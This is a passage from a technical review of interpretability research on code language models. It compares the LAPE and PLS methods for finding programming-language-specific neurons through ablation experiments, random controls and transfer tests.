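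The difference could also come from the data. Hidden states near the top help predict the next token, and in the GeeksforGeeks programs behind the MEXA scores, that token is often the same variable name in both languages, more often than in HumanEval-X. The upper layers might therefore match programs by the variable names the model is about to predict. MEXA also gives later tokens more weight, while Yin and colleagues used a plain average.

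Diera and colleagues' results fall between the two. They subtracted the overall average from every embedding, then compared the similarity of solutions to the same problem in different languages with that of solutions to different problems. The gap between the two similarities was largest from the middle to the later layers. But Llama 3.1 8B wasn't one of their three models, and their data were competition solutions by different programmers.

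Clone detection peaked at layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B even though, like MEXA, it depends on telling matching programs from others. The threshold may explain this, because clone detection applies a single cutoff to all pairs, whereas MEXA compares each translation only with other programs in the same two languages. If the benchmark mixes languages and the language part of each program's representation is large, true clones in different languages could fall below the cutoff while unrelated programs in the same language stay above it. Running both measures on the same programs, with different variable names in each language, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scores rather than the data.

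## Neurons selected by how often they fire

An embedding combines everything a layer computes, so it can't show which parts of a network handle a particular language. Kargaran's and Yin's groups therefore also looked at individual neurons. Both tried LAPE (language activation probability entropy), which picks out neurons that fire often for one or two languages and rarely for the rest. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) developed LAPE for human languages in *Language-Specific Neurons*.

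### From firing rates to a score

LAPE starts by running text in each language through the model and recording how often each neuron is active (above zero). The firing rate of a neuron for language k is

p(k) = active tokens in language k / all tokens in language k

Dividing the neuron's rates by their sum gives shares that add up to 1:

q(k) = p(k) / (p(1) + p(2) + … + p(L)), for L languages

The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the neuron's firing is spread over the languages:

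LAPE = −Σ q(k) ln q(k)

The score is 0 for a neuron that fires for only one language, and reaches its maximum, ln L, when all the rates are equal. Three neurons in a comparison of Java, C# and Python might score as follows:

| Firing rates (Java, C#, Python) | Shares | LAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.83 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |

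A neuron must then pass two thresholds to be selected. By default, its score must be in the lowest 1%, and its firing rate for at least one language must exceed the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. Without the second threshold, a neuron that fired on a single Java token and nowhere else could be selected, because it would have a perfect score of 0. A selected neuron counts as specific to every language for which it passes the second threshold. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, a neuron shared by several languages can therefore count as specific to each of them.

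In the example, LAPE would choose the Java neuron before the one shared by Java and C#. A strict cutoff would then discard the very neurons that could show the two languages belong together. But this bias depends on how many languages are in the comparison. The next table gives the score of a neuron that fires at a rate of 0.6 for one, two or three languages and at 0.05 for all the others:

| Languages compared | Fires for one | Fires for two | Fires for three |
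|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.82 |

With twelve languages, the eleven small rates add up to almost as much as the one large rate, so even a neuron that fires mainly for one language looks widely spread, and the shared neurons score slightly better. If the small rates were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the single-language neuron would again have the better score, 0.80 against 1.09. So LAPE tends to discard neurons shared by a family when there are few languages or when neurons almost never fire outside their own languages, but not in general.

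The second threshold matters more for code than for ordinary text. In the study by Kargaran and colleagues, it was 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a neuron had to fire on more than half of the tokens in some language. LAPE therefore finds neurons that stay active through much of a file. A neuron for a particular construct, such as one that responds only to `def` in Python or `impl` in Rust, can't qualify, however exclusive it is, because these keywords make up a small part of any file.

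### Eleven coding languages in two Llama models

Kargaran and colleagues applied LAPE to C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, and to English for comparison. HTML describes web pages and isn't usually considered a programming language. The researchers used up to 50,000 GitHub files for each of these languages and up to 50,000 Wikipedia articles for English. The files don't contain the same programs written in each language, so some of the selected neurons may respond to subject matter rather than to the language.

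The default settings selected different numbers of neurons for different languages. To make the languages comparable, the researchers selected the average number, about 400, for each. But a language with few distinctive neurons can reach 400 only by including less distinctive ones.

Both models have 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4, and a smaller group was in layers 18 to 22. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, which fits the last layers' role of producing tokens valid in a particular language. In Llama 3.1, the groups in layers 0 to 4 and 18 to 22 lie on either side of layers 8 to 15, which Yin and colleagues identify as concept layers.

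The paper reports the total number of exclusive neurons for all the programming languages combined, but not which languages share the remaining neurons. Counts of the neurons shared by each pair of languages would be the most direct evidence of language families that LAPE could provide.

The researchers then tested the neurons by setting them to zero (ablation) and measuring the effect on perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

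In Llama 3.1, removing a language's neurons raised perplexity mainly for that language, and in most cases the gap between the increase for that language and the increase for others grew as the researchers removed more neurons. The gap was smaller for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that the neurons selected for C# and Java also serve other languages, since these two had the highest alignment scores in Llama 3.1. This can't be the whole explanation, because C had a higher alignment score than C++ but didn't show the smaller gap, and HTML wasn't in the alignment test. HTML files often contain JavaScript and English text, which might explain why HTML has few neurons of its own.

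A weak effect also leaves it unclear which languages share the neurons. If Java and C# form a pair, removing the C# neurons should harm performance on Java more than on Ruby. The researchers discuss how well the damage was confined to the target language, but not which other languages were harmed.

In CodeLlama, removing the neurons for a programming language had little effect, and removing more than 12,500 sometimes harmed the other languages more than the target. Only English clearly had neurons specific to it. The researchers suspect that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons because its later training was mainly on code. That is plausible, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure, as with the alignment scores.

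### The opposite result on the same model

Yin and colleagues also applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B, but with only five languages. They had the model write solutions to the HumanEval-X problems and measured pass@3, the share of problems for which at least one of three attempts passes all the tests. The table shows how much the scores changed, relative to the intact model, after they removed the neurons selected for each language:

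| Neurons removed | Number | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,549 | −3.6% | −5.8% | +4.6% | −2.6% | +6.1% |
| Java | 1,693 | −5.4% | +4.3% | +3.1% | −2.6% | +21.2% |
| Python | 2,752 | −17.9% | −20.3% | −7.7% | −15.4% | −36.4% |
| Go | 1,260 | −14.3% | −8.7% | +1.5% | −2.6% | +18.2% |
| JavaScript | 1,994 | −7.1% | −10.1% | −10.7% | −10.3% | +15.2% |

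Removing the neurons LAPE selected for a language never harmed performance on that language the most. Removing the "Python" neurons harmed Python less than any other language, and removing the "Java" neurons improved performance on Java. Yin and colleagues conclude that LAPE is unreliable for code. They attribute this to constructs that many languages share, such as `for` loops, and to overlapping variable names and operators. Their alternative, the PLS score, also accounts for a neuron's effect on the model's loss.

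The pass@3 scores behind this table come from three attempts per problem, so each should correspond to a whole number of HumanEval-X's 164 problems. Yet the paper gives Go's score as 33.86% in three of the five rows, which would be 55.5 problems. Nearly all the scores after ablation match the result of applying the rounded percentage change to the original score.

The percentage changes correspond almost exactly to whole numbers of problems only if the intact model solved fewer problems than the paper's baselines imply, such as 56 rather than 78 in C++ and 33 rather than 67 in JavaScript. One guess is that the researchers measured the changes in an earlier run, perhaps with one attempt per problem, and then applied them to newer baselines. If so, the 21.2% gain for JavaScript is seven problems and the 4.3% gain for Java is three.

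Differences of a few problems could easily be noise. Yin and colleagues report no random ablations for LAPE, but they ran some when testing the PLS score on the same model. Removing 2,290 random neurons cut the JavaScript score by 38.8%, while removing 4,656 cut it by only 8.9%. The 36.4% fall in the JavaScript score after removing "Python" neurons is therefore weak evidence of a link between the two languages.

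### Why the two tests might disagree

Perplexity is a more sensitive measure than test results. It reflects small changes in the probability of every token, while a test result changes only when the model writes a program that passes where the old one failed, or the reverse.

Studies of human languages show a similar split. Tang and colleagues found that removing a language's LAPE neurons from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity mainly in that language. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) removed LAPE neurons from the same model but measured accuracy on multiple-choice tests. English accuracy fell from 45.79% to 45.76%, and Vietnamese accuracy rose from 37.2% to 38.3%. For all three languages they tested, removing the same number of random neurons harmed the target language more. Le and Li argue that a neuron can fire often for a language without being necessary for it.

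The two code studies may also have counted different things as neurons. Kargaran and colleagues used only feed-forward neurons, while Yin and colleagues' total for Llama 3.1 8B includes attention units and is roughly three times the model's number of feed-forward neurons.

The type of unit matters because LAPE depends on firing rates that differ between languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested LAPE at two points in the feed-forward part of Llama 3.1 8B. At the usual point, activations are positive about 25% of the time, and removing the selected neurons did 22.8 times as much damage to the target language as to the others. At a later point, where the model has multiplied the activation by a second signal, values are positive about half the time in every language, and the ratio fell to 3.9. Yin and colleagues' paper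 doesn't specify which units their LAPE test covered. If many of those units were also positive about half the time in every language, LAPE would have worked badly for a reason unrelated to code.

The choice of languages also affects the result. Tang and colleagues note that LAPE measures specificity only relative to the languages in the comparison. Yin and colleagues left out C#, so a neuron that fires for both Java and C# would look specific to Java. The larger number of neurons Yin and colleagues removed is a less likely explanation, because Kargaran and colleagues usually found a clearer effect in Llama 3.1 when they removed more.

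On balance, the perplexity results are better evidence that LAPE finds real language-specific neurons for code, although Kargaran and colleagues describe no random control either. Measuring both perplexity and test results after removing the same neurons would settle much of the disagreement.

### Neurons that LAPE misses

LAPE reduces each activation to active or inactive, which discards its magnitude. A neuron's activations might be positive for every language but much larger for one of them. Another neuron's might be negative for every language but much more negative for English. LAPE would not distinguish between the languages in either case.

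The distribution-aware method compares the full range of activations instead. For each neuron, it measures how much the distributions for every pair of languages overlap, then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least. The smaller group becomes the neuron's set of languages. Across seven human languages in Llama 3.1 8B, the single-language neurons found this way did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as LAPE's. LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect. The distribution-aware method found English neurons that did, and most of them had negative average activations on English text.

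The method also looks directly for groups of languages. About 93% of the neurons it linked to Chinese were shared with other languages, and more than half were shared only with Japanese. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages for the other languages harmed performance in both Chinese and Japanese. French and Spanish, by contrast, had far more neurons of their own than neurons they shared only with each other.

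This approach would suit Java and C#, whose language-specific neurons are hard to find with LAPE. If they follow the same pattern as Chinese and Japanese, most of their neurons would appear in a shared group.

### Related human languages

LAPE often finds neurons shared by related human languages. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250, or 77% of the Dutch neurons and 59% of the Afrikaans ones. So, as the arithmetic for larger sets of languages suggests, LAPE doesn't always discard the neurons that a language family shares.

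Kargaran and colleagues found the neurons for code concentrated in layers 0 to 4, but in the same model, those for human languages were concentrated in layers 17 to 28, with few in the early layers. Tang and colleagues had found a third pattern in Llama 2 70B, with about 7,000 neurons in the second layer, around 100 per layer through much of the middle and more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers. The position of language-specific neurons therefore depends on both the model and the languages, and the early-layer concentration for code may not hold in other models.

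Shared neurons don't always mean that languages are related. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found overlap between Indonesian and Malay and among the Romance languages, as expected, but also among Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which come from different parts of the world and have little in common except a shortage of training data. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) found that activations for Yami, an Austronesian language of Taiwan, resembled those for other Austronesian languages but also those for other languages with little data. They could not show that intervening on Yami's LAPE neurons had more effect than intervening on random ones. Rare programming languages such as COBOL could also look related to one another because they have little training data.

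*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) describes LAPE as less effective for finding relationships between languages. It instead takes the neurons that fire most often for each language and compares languages by the neurons they share. This keeps the neurons shared by a language family, but also those that fire for every language, so the amount of overlap means little unless it is compared with the overlap between unrelated languages.

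### Script and surface form

In the study by Gurgurov and colleagues, languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Chinese and Hindi, had many neurons but shared few of them with Latin-script languages. Script and ancestry are hard to separate in such data. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) separated them by writing the same sentences in two scripts.

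Researchers converted text in Hindi and other languages to the Latin alphabet and used LAPE to select a set of neurons for each version. The overlap between two sets, measured as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, was usually below 0.3 for the two versions of the same language and almost zero for the Latin version and English. The separation persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which could translate the converted text reasonably well, so a failure to understand the text doesn't explain the result.

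Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect on which neurons LAPE selected. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between the neurons selected from the original and shuffled text was often above 0.7. LAPE neurons therefore seem to depend more on which characters and words appear than on grammar.

The language models do contain information about ancestry and grammar. Verma and colleagues trained linear models to predict a language's family, syntax and sounds from neuron activity, and found that the neurons LAPE selected in both scripts were the best predictors. These neurons are a minority, so counting all shared neurons mostly measures similarity of form.

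Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder features that were active at the end of 30 sentences in Google's Gemma 3 models. The same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences. In the largest model, the overlap for the same sentence reached 0.65. A model can still have separate neurons for each script, even if it represents a sentence's meaning in much the same way in both. Karne counted all the active features, including those that represent meaning, while LAPE keeps only units that distinguish between languages, and script is one of the easiest ways to do that.

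Nearly all programming languages use the same alphabet, so their closest equivalent to script is surface syntax, such as braces, semicolons and keywords. If LAPE neurons also follow surface form in code, overlap between the neurons for Java and C# would mostly reflect their similar syntax.

C# and Visual Basic would make a good test of whether the neurons follow surface form. In their modern versions, both run on Microsoft's .NET platform and use the same libraries and much the same type system, but C# marks blocks with braces and Visual Basic marks them with English words. If the neurons do follow surface form, C# should share more of them with Java than with Visual Basic.

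## Neurons selected by their effect on the output

After LAPE failed in their own test, Yin and colleagues tried their programming language specialization (PLS) score on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the same five languages.

### The PLS score

The PLS score multiplies the size of a neuron's activation, a, by the size of the loss gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. For neuron n and language L:

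PLS(n, L) = the average of |a| × |∂loss/∂a| over code samples in L

The product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron's activation were set to zero. If the loss were linear in the activation, moving the activation from a to 0 would change the loss by −a × ∂loss/∂a. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same derivation for image-recognition networks, where engineers use the estimate to decide which units to delete.

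For example, removing a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 should raise the loss by about 0.6. If the gradient were 0, the neuron would score 0 however often it fired. If the gradient were +0.3, removing the neuron should lower the loss by 0.6, but the PLS score would still be 0.6 because it ignores the sign. A neuron with a high score may therefore either help or hurt the model's performance on a language.

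The estimate can be far off when the loss doesn't change linearly with a neuron's activation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an output equal to 1 − e^(−5a). When a = 1, setting a to zero changes the output by 0.993, but activation times gradient gives only 0.034. Something similar could happen with tokens the model predicts almost with certainty, because a small change to one neuron then hardly affects the loss. A neuron that helps place the colon after a Python function header might be essential and still score close to zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which studies a related shortcut, recommends flagging unreliable estimates and correcting them with a second-order calculation.

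Program length could also distort the score. Yin and colleagues sum the loss over all the tokens in a program instead of averaging it, so an activation near the start of a long program can affect many later terms. If the Java samples were longer than the Python ones, a neuron that was equally useful per token in both languages might score higher for Java.

### Choosing the neurons

To select neurons, the researchers first discard those whose score is below a fixed threshold in every language. They then keep a neuron only if its highest score is at least 1.5 times its second-highest. Finally, they rank the neurons by their highest score, take the top 1%, and assign each to the language in which it scores highest.

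The second step decides what the method can reveal about language families. These four imaginary neurons would all pass the first step:

| C++ score | Java score | Python score | Highest ÷ second-highest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | C++ neuron |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | C++ neuron |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 1.1 | rejected |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.0 | rejected |

The third neuron in the table is the best evidence that C++ and Java belong together, but the 1.5-times rule excludes it, because the rule always excludes neurons that matter equally to two languages. Whether LAPE keeps such a neuron depends on the other languages in the comparison. Under the 1.5-times rule, any grouping can appear only indirectly, when removing the "C++ neurons" also harms Java because some of them resemble the second neuron. Even if removing them doesn't harm Java, the two languages could still share a great deal.

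The rejected neurons would be more informative. Counting the ones that score highly for both C++ and Java but not for Python, and doing the same for every other pair, would measure grouping directly without removing any neurons. Adding C# would also help, since Kargaran and colleagues had trouble separating its neurons from Java's.

The number of neurons selected for each language varies widely. In Llama, Python has 4,656 and Go has 315. Yin and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the score's reliance on aggregated activations and gradients, which can be larger for some languages than for others. In Qwen, Go has 6,110 neurons, more than three times as many as Java, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to how distinctive a language is.

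A different scoring method might also choose mostly different neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two gradient-based methods on six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions, in models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Of the neurons that at least one method chose for a task, both chose only 16%. The important neurons also varied from one example to the next. Those that recurred in at least half the examples typically made up about 4% of the important neurons in any one example. Averages over many programs, like the PLS score, hide this variation.

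### What happened when the neurons were removed

Yin and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero while the model wrote solutions to the 164 HumanEval-X problems. Each prompt contains a function declaration and a description of what the function should do. The model had three attempts at each problem, as in the LAPE test. Zheng and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem, which gives a much steadier estimate.

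As a control, the researchers removed an equal number of random neurons. Each cell below gives the percentage change in the number of problems solved, first for the selected neurons and then for the random ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the changes were:

| Neurons removed | Number | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | −85.9 / −34.6 | −35.8 / −14.8 | +3.9 / −21.0 | −28.1 / −29.8 | −23.9 / −38.8 |
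| Java | 1,008 | −9.0 / −24.3 | −44.4 / +3.7 | −2.6 / −1.3 | +1.6 / −21.1 | +11.9 / −10.4 |
| Python | 4,656 | −38.5 / −23.1 | −25.9 / −18.5 | −82.9 / −18.4 | −22.8 / −10.5 | −77.6 / −8.9 |
| Go | 315 | −19.2 / −10.3 | 0.0 / +8.6 | −3.9 / +3.9 | −87.7 / −5.3 | +7.5 / +4.5 |

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they were:

| Neurons removed | Number | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
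| C++ | 1,931 | −49.2 / −7.7 | −23.8 / −0.8 | −10.3 / +0.8 | −17.1 / −0.9 | −13.0 / −0.6 |
| Java | 1,809 | −6.2 / +0.8 | −47.6 / −6.4 | −4.8 / −1.6 | −12.8 / +0.9 | 0.0 / −0.6 |
| Python | 9,400 | −5.4 / −19.2 | −20.9 / −22.2 | −42.9 / −28.6 | −4.3 / −27.3 | −1.2 / −16.1 |
| Go | 6,110 | −4.6 / −11.5 | −13.5 / −14.3 | −7.1 / −12.7 | −94.0 / −18.7 | −6.2 / −9.9 |

The fifth set, the JavaScript neurons, cut the JavaScript score by 43.3% in Llama and 18.6% in Qwen, compared with 1.5% and 3.7% for random neurons.

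Every set of neurons harmed performance in its own language most. Unlike the scores in the researchers' LAPE test, nearly all the scores here correspond to a whole number of problems, which makes them easier to trust.

Yin and colleagues interpret the drops in other languages' scores as a sign that the languages are related. Removing the C++ neurons cut the Java score by 35.8% in Llama and 23.8% in Qwen, which they attribute to shared C-style syntax. They also cite Python and JavaScript, two dynamically typed scripting languages. Removing the Python neurons cut the JavaScript score by 77.6% in Llama but by only 1.2% in Qwen.

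### Subtracting the random damage

These percentages include damage that removing any neurons might have caused. Li and Subramani correct for this by subtracting the accuracy lost in a random control. Yin and colleagues publish the control scores but don't subtract them, so the next table is a new calculation from their figures. It shows how many more percentage points each language lost with the selected neurons removed than with the random ones removed. A negative number means removing the random neurons did more harm.

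| Model and neurons removed | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, C++ | 24.4 | 10.4 | −11.6 | −0.6 | −6.1 |
| Llama, Java | −7.3 | 23.8 | 0.6 | −7.9 | −9.1 |
| Llama, Python | 7.3 | 3.7 | 29.9 | 4.3 | 28.1 |
| Llama, Go | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 28.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, C++ | 32.9 | 17.7 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen, Java | 5.5 | 31.7 | 2.4 | 9.8 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, Python | −11.0 | −1.0 | 11.0 | −16.5 | −14.6 |
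| Qwen, Go | −5.5 | −0.6 | −4.3 | 53.7 | −3.7 |

With 164 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 164) ≈ 0.039

According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), two models' scores on a test of this size typically have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem usually lowers the threshold to 8 points, because many of the same problems are hard for both models. That comparison requires the individual results, and Yin and colleagues' published tables give only total scores.

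Each set's effect on its own language exceeds the 8-point threshold, and all but Python in Qwen clearly exceed the 11-point threshold. PLS therefore finds neurons that matter especially to one language.

Far fewer links between languages remain. The link from C++ to Java remains in both models, although in Llama its 10.4 points fall between the two thresholds. The link from Python to JavaScript is the strongest in Llama, but in Qwen the Python neurons damaged JavaScript much less than random neurons did. Most of the other links above 8 points come from Qwen's C++ neurons, which harmed every language.

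Testing this many pairs would probably produce a few large differences by chance. The C++ to Java link appears in both models, which makes it more convincing than its size in Llama suggests. The 28.1-point difference for Python and JavaScript is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one model.

### C++ and Java

Llama solved 31.7% of the Java problems with its 2,290 C++ neurons removed, but 40.2% with 4,656 random neurons removed, about twice as many. The link from C++ to Java therefore doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of random neurons for the comparison.

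C-style syntax alone is a poor explanation for the link between C++ and Java in Llama. Go and JavaScript also use braces and C-like loops, but removing the C++ neurons harmed them no more than removing random neurons did. C++ and Java share other features that could matter. Both put the type before the variable name, as in `int x`, and both write a list's element type in angle brackets, as in `vector<int>` and `List<Integer>`.

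In Qwen, the link between C++ and Java is larger but less selective. Disabling the C++ neurons lowers Java's score by 17.7 points more than disabling random ones, compared with 12.2 for JavaScript, 11.6 for Go and 8.5 for Python. These neurons seem to be useful for code in general, and Java's drop is only 5.5 points larger than JavaScript's. The Qwen result is therefore clear evidence that Java depends on some of the C++ neurons, but weaker evidence that it depends on them more than other languages do.

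The reverse link is weaker. Compared with removing random neurons, removing the Java neurons lowered the C++ score by 7.3 points less in Llama and 5.5 points more in Qwen. Yin and colleagues call the relationship asymmetric, which would make sense if the model handled Java mostly with structure it also uses for C++, but needed much additional structure for C++.

Llama is weak evidence for this asymmetry because its C++ set was more than twice the size of its Java set. The control was also erratic. Removing 1,008 random neurons lowered the C++ score by 11.6 points, but removing 1,148 others lowered it by only 2.4. Removing the Java neurons hurt C++ slightly more than removing this second random group. Qwen provides a fairer comparison because its two sets are almost equal in size. Removing its C++ neurons still hurts Java about three times as much as removing its Java neurons hurts C++, but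 some of that difference may arise because its C++ neurons are more widely useful.

### Python and JavaScript

In Llama, the Python neurons were almost as important to JavaScript as to Python. Removing them reduced the number of Python problems the model solved from 76 to 13, and the number of JavaScript problems from 67 to 15. This is odd because each neuron had to score at least 1.5 times higher for Python than for JavaScript.

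One explanation is that PLS estimates each neuron's effect separately, while the test removes thousands at once, and their combined effect may be quite different. Another is that both scores fell so close to zero that the test could no longer show which language the removal had harmed more. Removing the neurons in smaller steps would help distinguish these explanations. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends this for a similar problem, along with controls that reduce the model's general ability by the same amount.

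Because Qwen showed the opposite result, Yin and colleagues suggest that the two models encode these languages in fundamentally different ways. The Qwen test doesn't establish this, because its Python neurons weren't very specific to Python. Removing all 9,400 reduced the number of Python problems Qwen solved by 54, but removing 9,400 random neurons still reduced it by 36. If the set missed much of what Qwen uses for Python, it would also have missed much of what Python shares with JavaScript.

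Qwen's high starting score for JavaScript also makes damage harder to see. The intact model solved 161 of the 164 JavaScript problems but only 117 to 130 of the same problems in the other languages. Because a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, a model can get noticeably worse without its score falling much. If each attempt at a problem has a 90% chance of succeeding, the model has a 99.9% chance of solving it. If each attempt has a 70% chance, the model still has a 97.3% chance. Even so, the model solved 26 fewer JavaScript problems after 9,400 random neurons were removed and only 2 fewer after the Python neurons were removed, so the high starting score can't explain the whole result.

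The link may also run in the other direction in Qwen. Removing its JavaScript neurons lowered the Python score by about 9 points more than removing random ones did, though it also lowered the C++ score by about 7. In Llama, removing the JavaScript neurons improved the Python score, which Yin and colleagues interpret as possible competition between the two languages. It could also be noise, since removing 315 random neurons from the same model raised its Java score by seven problems.

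### Weaknesses of the random control

The selected and random sets contain equal numbers of neurons within each comparison, but the numbers differ greatly between languages. Le and Li define a neuron set as language-specific if removing it does disproportionate damage to its language when the same number of neurons is removed in each case. By that standard, the damage that removing Llama's Python neurons did to JavaScript can fairly be compared with the damage it did to Java, but not with the damage from removing Go's 315 neurons, because the two sets differ in size.

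Even within a single comparison, matching the number of selected and random neurons may not be enough. The percentages in Yin and colleagues' tables imply that Llama has about 1.37 million neurons, close to the total number of outputs from the weight matrices in its attention and feed-forward parts, about 1.38 million. If they counted these outputs, the sets mix several kinds of unit, and a random set could contain a different mix from the selected one. Li and Subramani match their random sets by type as well as number. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), a study of neurons for English grammar, removes equal numbers of random neurons from each layer. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) repeats its random choice five times. Doing the same for Llama would have shown how much its control scores vary.

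A few unusually important neurons could explain why the random results are so erratic. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out that some neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. A random set that included some of these neurons could do far more damage than another set of the same size.

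These outlier neurons also cast doubt on the set that Yin and colleagues call language-agnostic, which contains 12,087 neurons in Llama with high activation in all five languages. Removing the set reduced every score to zero, which they take as evidence that its neurons encode universal programming constructs. But selecting neurons by a measure that includes the size of the activation would favour the outliers, and removing those might well stop the model from writing anything, including English. Testing the damaged model on ordinary text would show whether the effect is limited to code.

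The language-agnostic neurons may also explain many of the negative numbers in the subtraction table. They make up 0.88% of Llama's neurons, so a random set of 4,656 would include about 41 of them on average. The 1.5-times rule is designed to keep such neurons out of the selected sets. Random neurons should therefore do more harm to unrelated languages than selected ones, so a negative number doesn't mean two languages are especially far apart. The positive links are more impressive because the rule makes them less likely.

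### Need and shared meaning

Setting a neuron to zero can degrade the model's output for reasons that have little to do with the neuron's function. As Hanna and colleagues note, activations are seldom exactly zero, so the change can give later layers inputs that never occurred in training. It is then hard to tell whether the model depended on the neuron's information or was disrupted by an unusual value. The random control only partly corrects for this, because PLS favours neurons with large activations, for which zero may be a much more unusual value.

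Researchers can also replace a neuron's activation with one it produces for a different input, instead of setting it to zero. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model related to the one that Yin and colleagues used. The study measured how much more a set of neurons mattered to its own kind of task than to others. For language tasks, both methods showed specialization, but the effect was 19.6 with replaced activations and 8.5 with zeros. For code, one could replace a neuron's activation during a C++ problem with its average activation for Java. If the model still solved the problem, the neuron probably has a similar function in both languages.

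Even a clean result would only show that both languages need some of the same neurons. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that one neuron can serve several unrelated functions. A neuron might help with angle brackets in C++ and with something different in Java, and removing it would then harm performance on both languages even though the two uses are unrelated. Evidence from single features, such as the one that responded to `RLock`, `mutex` and `synchronized`, is better in this respect because it shows what the languages have in common.

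The test also counts a misunderstood problem and a missing semicolon as the same failure. For example, removing 315 neurons from Llama cut the number of Go problems it solved from 57 to 7. Those neurons might hold much of what Llama knows about Go, or they might mainly keep it from importing packages it doesn't use. Go rejects programs with unused variables or imports, and Zheng and colleagues suggested that this was why models' Go solutions often failed to compile.

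Sorting the failed programs by type of error would be an easy way to investigate what the neurons shared by C++ and Java do. Zheng and colleagues divided failures into wrong answers, crashes, syntax and compilation errors, and unfinished programs. If removing the C++ neurons mostly caused compilation errors in Java, the two languages probably share neurons for syntax. If the Java programs compiled but gave wrong answers, the shared neurons would be more likely to deal with program logic.

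## Whether the groupings predict transfer and translation

If a model handles Java and Swift in similar ways, training it on Java should improve its Swift more than training it on Python does. Testing such predictions checks the groupings without relying on a similarity score or a method of selecting neurons. Yun and colleagues tested their groups on fine-tuning, the order of training languages, and translation. Other researchers have studied transfer among many more languages.

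### Fine-tuning on Java or Python

Yun and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,500 pairs of code and descriptions in either Java or Python. They tested both versions on 700 pairs in each of four less common languages: Kotlin, Swift, Haskell and AppleScript. In one task, the model described code in English, and BLEU-4 measured how many short word sequences its description shared with a human one. In the other, the model searched for the code that matched a description.

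Both versions beat the original model on all four languages. Training on Java raised the description scores by 5.7% to 19.8%, and training on Python by 7.1% to 16.2%. Kotlin and Swift gained more from Java in both tasks, and AppleScript gained more from Python. The ranges overlap so much that the choice of language seems to matter less than whether the model is fine-tuned at all. Much of the gain probably comes from learning the task itself, such as how long a description should be.

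The researchers ran each version three times and found statistically significant gains, but their tests compared the fine-tuned models with the original, not with each other. The tests therefore confirm that fine-tuning helps, but not that fine-tuning on Java improves Swift performance more than fine-tuning on Python does.

Kotlin's result doesn't follow from the six clusters, which put Kotlin with Rust, JavaScript and Go, and Java with C and C++. Kotlin's designers built it to run on Java's platform and use Java's libraries, which explains the result better. The clusters give a clear prediction only for Swift, grouped with Java, and AppleScript, grouped with Python. Both predictions were right, but guessing at random between two source languages would get both right one time in four.

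### Transfer among many languages

Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, fine-tuned CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters, on one source language at a time and tested it on as many as 41 others. This took 58 fine-tuned models. The average scores, out of 1, were:

| Task | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | No fine-tuning |
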